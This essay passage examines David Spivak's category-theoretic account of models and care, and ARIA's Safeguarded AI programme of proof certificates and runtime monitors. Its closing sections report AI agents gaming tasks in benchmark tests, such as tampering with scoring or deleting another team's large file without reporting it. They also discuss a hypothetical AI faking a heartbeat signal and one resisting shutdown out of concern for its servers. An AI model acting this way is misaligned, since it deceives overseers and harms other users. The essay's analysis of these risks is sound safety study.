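Spivak's definition of accuracy also has a problem. He says that people's knowledge is accurate to the extent that acting on it brings them good luck in their worldly affairs. A member who sincerely believes in the tea and grows rich by selling it would then have accurate knowledge. The definition works badly for Spivak's own examples too. Being wrong about where a president was born rarely harms anyone, and it may help someone get on with neighbours who make the same mistake. Being wrong about the climate mostly harms other people.

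Spivak does not report testing the hypothesis. In the 2010 talk, he had listed how dishonesty affects a network's ability to learn as one of his open questions. The club example shows that the question extends beyond dishonesty, since everyone in the club may be sincere.

### What the chapter adds

Ologs, common ground and the network of overlaps all predate *Categories as Mathematical Models*. In that chapter, Spivak adds a general account of models, which covers sonar displays and vector spaces as well as databases, and argues that functors are a good way to connect models. He doesn't argue that people who connect their models will come to agree, or that what they agree on will be true.

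The third postulate doesn't help here, because the club's models relate to one another very well. The second is closer to Spivak's definition of accuracy, since both depend on how people fare when they use what they know. But the second postulate makes a model's value depend on who uses it, and the seller's model of the tea serves the seller. Agreement on matters of fact needs a standard that doesn't vary from user to user, and neither postulate provides one.

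### Disagreements that aren't about facts

Topos Institute's *The Sun is Good* (2025), an essay on modelling the world, questions the idea that people should start with the facts. It describes a couple, Alice and Bob, arguing about sunscreen, which Alice thinks people should wear every day. Bob cites studies that attribute most of the risk of deadly skin cancer to sunburn in childhood, and Alice responds with stories of people she knew who tanned and later died. They could agree on every statistic about skin cancer and still have the same argument, because Alice feels that Bob would listen if he cared about her, while Bob hates being pushed into things and has an almost religious sense that the sun is good.

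The essay recommends that people write down these hidden models too. Topos Institute is building CatColab for this purpose, software that lets people construct different modelling languages and translate between them. AI would suggest refinements to a model, and its human author would choose among them. This is close to Spivak's original plan, but with less emphasis on agreement. People would first explain how they see things, then look for common ground only where they need it.

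The essay also warns that heavy reliance on public models causes "runaway harm beyond the edges of the model". In one of its examples, zoning in Berkeley, California, a system that turned residents' views into numerical scores would exclude anyone who couldn't express themselves in the approved terms. If residents wrote in plain text instead, officials could combine their views however they liked. The warning also applies to accurate models. Every entry in the dog tables could be true while Wally was seriously ill, and a council that looked after dogs using only those tables would never find out.

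The essay is less convincing when it says that there is no "ground truth" to compare models with. It gives the belief that vaccines cause autism as an example of a wrong model, but describes the correction as showing that this belief is inconsistent with other models that seem reasonable. Members of the tea club could make the same objection to the cardiologist's model. Their blood pressure should count against their view, whether or not anyone has modelled it.

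### Recipes and moving parts

Spivak himself came to think ologs were too limited, for a different reason. He was trying to describe recipes, in which each step is a small recipe of its own. Chopping carrots, for example, means getting out a knife and a board, putting a carrot on the board and bringing the knife down repeatedly. He could write an olog for the steps in a recipe, but found it hard to express that each step was also a recipe.

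This led him to *operads*, which are like categories except that an arrow can start from several objects at once. Such an arrow can describe how several parts fit together into a whole, which can then be part of something larger.

Operads suited a question Spivak had asked from the beginning, which was how a large number of people, each with a limited understanding, could form a group that makes decisions as a unit. Common ground explains how two people might understand each other, but a group whose members understand each other perfectly may still be unable to act.

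By 2024 Spivak was calling the database in everyone's head only a "first stab" at how people make sense of the world together. He said databases are static, whereas the world is dynamic. If Smith and Wally move house, the tables can contain their old address or their new one, but they don't describe the move. His second attempt treats each thing as a dynamical system that takes in inputs and produces outputs, with many small systems wired together into a larger one. The information flowing between them might change the wiring. He admires the mathematics of such systems but thinks it leaves out something important, which he calls care.

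## What can be checked, and who judges a model

In May 2021, Spivak helped organise an online summit for category theorists and researchers in AI safety, which aims to keep powerful AI systems from doing serious harm. The summit grew out of exchanges between Topos Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does mathematical research on the safety of AI that is smarter than humans. Hirsh's *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* explained that the summit was motivated by the lack of good mathematical abstractions for ideas AI safety depends on, such as agency and control.

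In his lecture "Cultivating Strategies", Spivak accepted that mature AI outside anyone's control would be dangerous, but asked whether people were already giving great power to "uncontrolled and immature intelligent processes". He was interested in what he called distributed intelligence, which includes human minds and cultures as well as computers and corporations. The comparison has some force, since a company can pursue profit in ways that few of its employees would choose. But unlike a computer program, a company consists of people who can refuse an order or resign.

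Hirsh, the summit's recorder, overheard several conversations in which the two groups talked past each other. In one, a safety researcher who wanted to build truthful AI protested that some models, such as that of a flat earth, are totally wrong. A category theorist agreed that some models are strictly better than others but said that none are true. Hirsh sympathised with the category theorists, but noticed that they mostly questioned the other side's concepts without offering tools to work on the problem.

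### A model of the AI system's surroundings

Some of the category theorists later set out to build such tools. David Jaz Myers, another of the summit's lecturers, leads "Double Categorical Systems Theory for Safeguarded AI", with Spivak on the team. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the project through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. The project aims to build "an explainable and auditable model of an autonomous AI system's deployment environment", according to its description, quoted in *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez, 2025). Stakeholders and experts would design the model together, with help from computers. The description is not a statement by Spivak, and Baez credits the proposal to Myers, Sophie Libkind and Owen Lynch.

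A double category has two kinds of arrow instead of one. In this project, roughly, one kind connects systems and the other compares them. Engineers could model a ship's engine and rudder separately, connect the two models, and later replace the engine model with a simpler one that behaves the same way in the respects that matter. The project combines two of Spivak's older interests, building wholes out of parts and translating between models.

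David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, wanted to use AI systems that were too powerful to release but could still be contained. In an interview quoted in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (Baez, 2025), he said that such a system could design special-purpose agents with "quantitative safety guarantees relative to specific contexts of use". The guarantees would be limited to those contexts, which is an important qualification.

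### What a proof certificate establishes

The guarantee is a *proof certificate*, which ARIA's *Funded projects* describes as an efficiently checkable argument that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies a specification. The *controller* is the part that acts. The *world model* is an explicit description of its surroundings that predicts the effects of the controller's actions, and the *specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable.

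Suppose a submarine's autopilot has to hold a set depth.

- In the world model, currents push the submarine up or down by at most 1 metre a minute.
- The controller removes half of the remaining error each minute.
- The specification requires the error never to exceed 10 metres.

If the error is now e metres, in a minute it will be e/2 + d metres, where d is the current's push and lies between −1 and 1. If e is at most 10 metres in either direction, the next error is at most 10/2 + 1 = 6 metres, which is within the limit. The same calculation applies to every later minute, so a submarine that starts within the limit always stays within it. The certificate consists of the 10-metre band and this inequality. It covers voyages of any length, and a computer can check it in a moment.

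Certificates for real systems are much harder to find, especially when the controller is a neural network. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann proposes having AI search for certificates and a small trusted program check them. This is sensible because an invalid certificate should fail the check however capable the AI that produced it, so nobody has to trust that AI.

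Suppose that a real current pushes the submarine down by 6 metres a minute. If the submarine starts at the right depth, its error grows to 6 metres, then 9, then 10.5, exceeding the limit in the third minute. The certificate is still correct, because it applies to a submarine in the world model, where such currents don't exist. It doesn't address whether that model serves the crew well enough, which is the subject of Spivak's second postulate.

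A specification can also leave out something important. The autopilot could hold its depth perfectly and still hit an underwater mountain. A specification that allowed any depth would be easy to certify but worthless, like the functor that sends every action on the windowpane to the identity.

Ammann acknowledges that trust in a verified system ultimately depends on its specifications and assumptions, and wants people to audit these carefully. The certificate still helps considerably, because nobody has to consider how the autopilot behaves in every possible sequence of currents. The main question about the sea is whether a current ever exceeds 1 metre a minute, and an oceanographer can investigate that without knowing how the autopilot works.

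The programme also plans to compare observations with the world model while a system is running. A monitor on the submarine would detect the 6-metre push in the first minute, before the submarine broke the limit. But the monitor relies on the depth gauge. If the gauge had stuck at the set depth, its readings would fit the model, just as Wally's two false addresses agreed with each other.

### ARIA's change of plan

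ARIA originally hoped to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. By November 2025, Dalrymple had released all but a few teams from the main project, according to *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on Baez's blog Azimuth. The remaining parts were software for programming with concepts from category theory, Myers's general theory of how to build systems from smaller parts, and some example applications. Myers, Libkind and others were supposed to write a 300-page account of the whole approach by September 2026.

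Ammann says ARIA revised the plan because AI had advanced faster than it expected and a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning strand and moved its £18 million to tools for modelling and verification. It now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

The categorical work continued through these changes. ARIA still lists Myers's project as active, and Ammann describes "categorical and diagrammatic foundations" as the programme's bet for combining many kinds of model in one framework. She says that electronic circuits, computer programs and several kinds of scientific model are all collections of objects related by rules. The programme's most ambitious aim is something like Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model of databases, but for uncertain knowledge and with AI agents as the heaviest users.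 Spivak started with a similar idea, treating databases as models of what people know.

ARIA's bet on category theory doesn't show that verification needs it. Ammann's own example of success is the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, which its developers verified without category theory. It withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. The case for category theory rests on systems that mix software, physical processes and chance, where engineers have to combine different kinds of models. Matteo Capucci, who works on the programme, commented under Baez's post that much of the work is combining existing techniques, and that the novelty is mostly in doing it all at once.

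### Who decides?

At the end of *Categories as Mathematical Models*, Spivak asks who decides that a category adequately models a subject. He leaves the question open, but suggests that category theory would be a truly profound model of modelling if it could describe the relationship between subject, model and modeller.

Ammann treats a similar question as partly political. Someone has to choose how much risk is acceptable, and she wants the people affected to have an informed say. She also points out that a regulator needs good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in question. Such procedures can make a decision legitimate, but they can't make the model right. If everyone the navy consults wrongly believes that currents never exceed 1 metre a minute, the submarine will still sink too far.

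*Who cares about a computation?* (Spivak, 2026) provides material for another answer. The essay doesn't mention the chapter, so connecting them is an interpretation. Spivak begins with the time when computers were people, often women, who did long calculations by hand. Alan Turing worked out the mechanism of what they did. They could read a page, erase and rewrite what was on it, turn to another page and keep track of where they were, and his theoretical machine could do the same. But Turing left out why these people worked so carefully. Spivak says they did so because they cared about something, such as the mission, their families or mathematics.

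Spivak provisionally defines caring about something as seeing a possibility for it, such as a happy life for a child, and remaining faithful to that possibility "beyond any particular model, measurement, or goal". People who care try to learn the thing's actual condition. They accept it when their findings show that their model was wrong, their measurement no longer tracks the thing, or their goal needs to change.

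In Spivak's main example, a computer is in charge of a patient and succeeds if it detects a heartbeat. The computer might install a device that plays heartbeat sounds while the patient dies. Someone who cared would realise that the measurement no longer showed whether the patient was alive, and would rush to check on the patient. Spivak says this person doesn't need a perfect objective, because no particular objective covers everything they are answerable to.

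A proof certificate wouldn't prevent this. If the specification requires only that a microphone pick up a heartbeat, a controller that plays the sound of one satisfies it, and a computer could verify that. A nurse who cared about the patient would reject the specification.

If we read the essay as an answer to the chapter's question, the person to judge a model is someone who cares about its subject. This standard improves on the second postulate in one way, because it depends less on the user's success and more on the condition of the people the model is about. Under the second postulate, the tea seller's model has value because it serves the seller. Someone who cared about the customers would have to look at their blood pressure, whatever the sales figures were.

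Care is a good quality in a judge, but we can't tell which judge is right by how much each one cares. Two doctors can care equally about a patient and still disagree about whether a test is reliable, and a devoted parent may not know how to read a heart monitor. Spivak partly recognised this in his 2024 talk, where he said that caring effectively for something requires a sense of how it operates.

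Spivak's definition of care also conflicts with one of his own examples. He says that care isn't the same as goodness, and gives the example of Hitler, who he says cared about a Germany without Jews but was wrong about what was keeping the country from thriving. But the definition requires people who care to let the facts correct their models, and Hitler didn't. Either he didn't care in Spivak's sense, or care requires less openness to correction than the definition suggests, which would make it a much weaker qualification for judging a model.

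### Machines that care

Spivak writes that present-day computers "do not care." He compares them to a wire, which conducts current but supplies no voltage, and the person who cares to the battery. But he bets that people will eventually invent "careputers". He imagines an AI that takes responsibility for the servers it runs on. It would seek to know their health beyond any particular maintenance target, and it would be bothered when they deteriorate. Fixing the servers should be an easier way to relieve that bother than silencing the alarm.

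People often don't meet this demanding condition. Someone with a rotten tooth can take painkillers for weeks because that is easier than seeing a dentist. Spivak says evolution made such feelings hard to override, though fallible. He may be right, but that makes the difference between a person and a possible machine look like one of degree.

Spivak describes his problem as adjacent to the alignment problem. He says that work on alignment usually aims to make a machine do what we want, whereas he asks what it would take for a machine to want anything itself. Success on his problem could make alignment harder, because an AI that really wanted its servers to keep running would have a reason to resist an engineer who needed to switch them off.

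### Testing the evidence

Spivak thinks working with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, makes it obvious that they don't care. He reports that, as of 2026, they go off track and do a poor job unless he supervises them closely.

Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, suggest that this is not true of all work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated models' *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. METR's original results showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update adds much longer tasks, and models are still improving exponentially at work that a computer can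 check. Nobody has to supervise a model during these tasks, though it still fails half of those that are as long as its time horizon.

Spivak may nevertheless be right about his own work, since there is no answer key for a new mathematical definition or a philosophical essay. METR's results on tasks that require judgement fit his experience better. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

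None of this shows whether the models care, because whether a worker finishes a job also depends on skill. The long tasks weaken Spivak's evidence but don't bear on his claim. The failures of judgement don't confirm the claim, but they are more relevant to the question about the modeller. An evaluation is a model in Spivak's sense, because its designer has to choose which aspects of a system to foreground, and in METR's test the AI models chose badly. They are improving quickly, so it would be unwise to assume that they will always choose badly.

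Tests by Gray Swan, a security startup, come closer to the heartbeat example. The company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a benchmark of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store did so by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. It finished without filing a report.

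OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. If no present-day computer cares, as Spivak says, then a lack of care can't explain why one model cheats nearly eighty times as often as another, and it doesn't make frequent cheating inevitable. A hospital choosing between these models would have good reason to look at their cheating rates, whatever it thought about care.

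Spivak can accept all of this. He says the computer may fake the heartbeat unless another condition rules it out, and developers may have trained some models with many such conditions. A low rate of cheating is therefore compatible with his claim. A high rate is too, but it isn't good evidence for the claim, because people who are capable of caring also falsify records.

A better test would use a measurement that fails in a way the developers hadn't anticipated. For example, a heart monitor might pick up the patient in the next bed, and the testers could see whether the agent looked for other signs of its own patient's condition. An agent that did this reliably in many unfamiliar settings would satisfy the part of Spivak's definition that concerns behaviour. Spivak would still want to know whether the patient's condition bothered the agent, and he says he doesn't know how to specify that.
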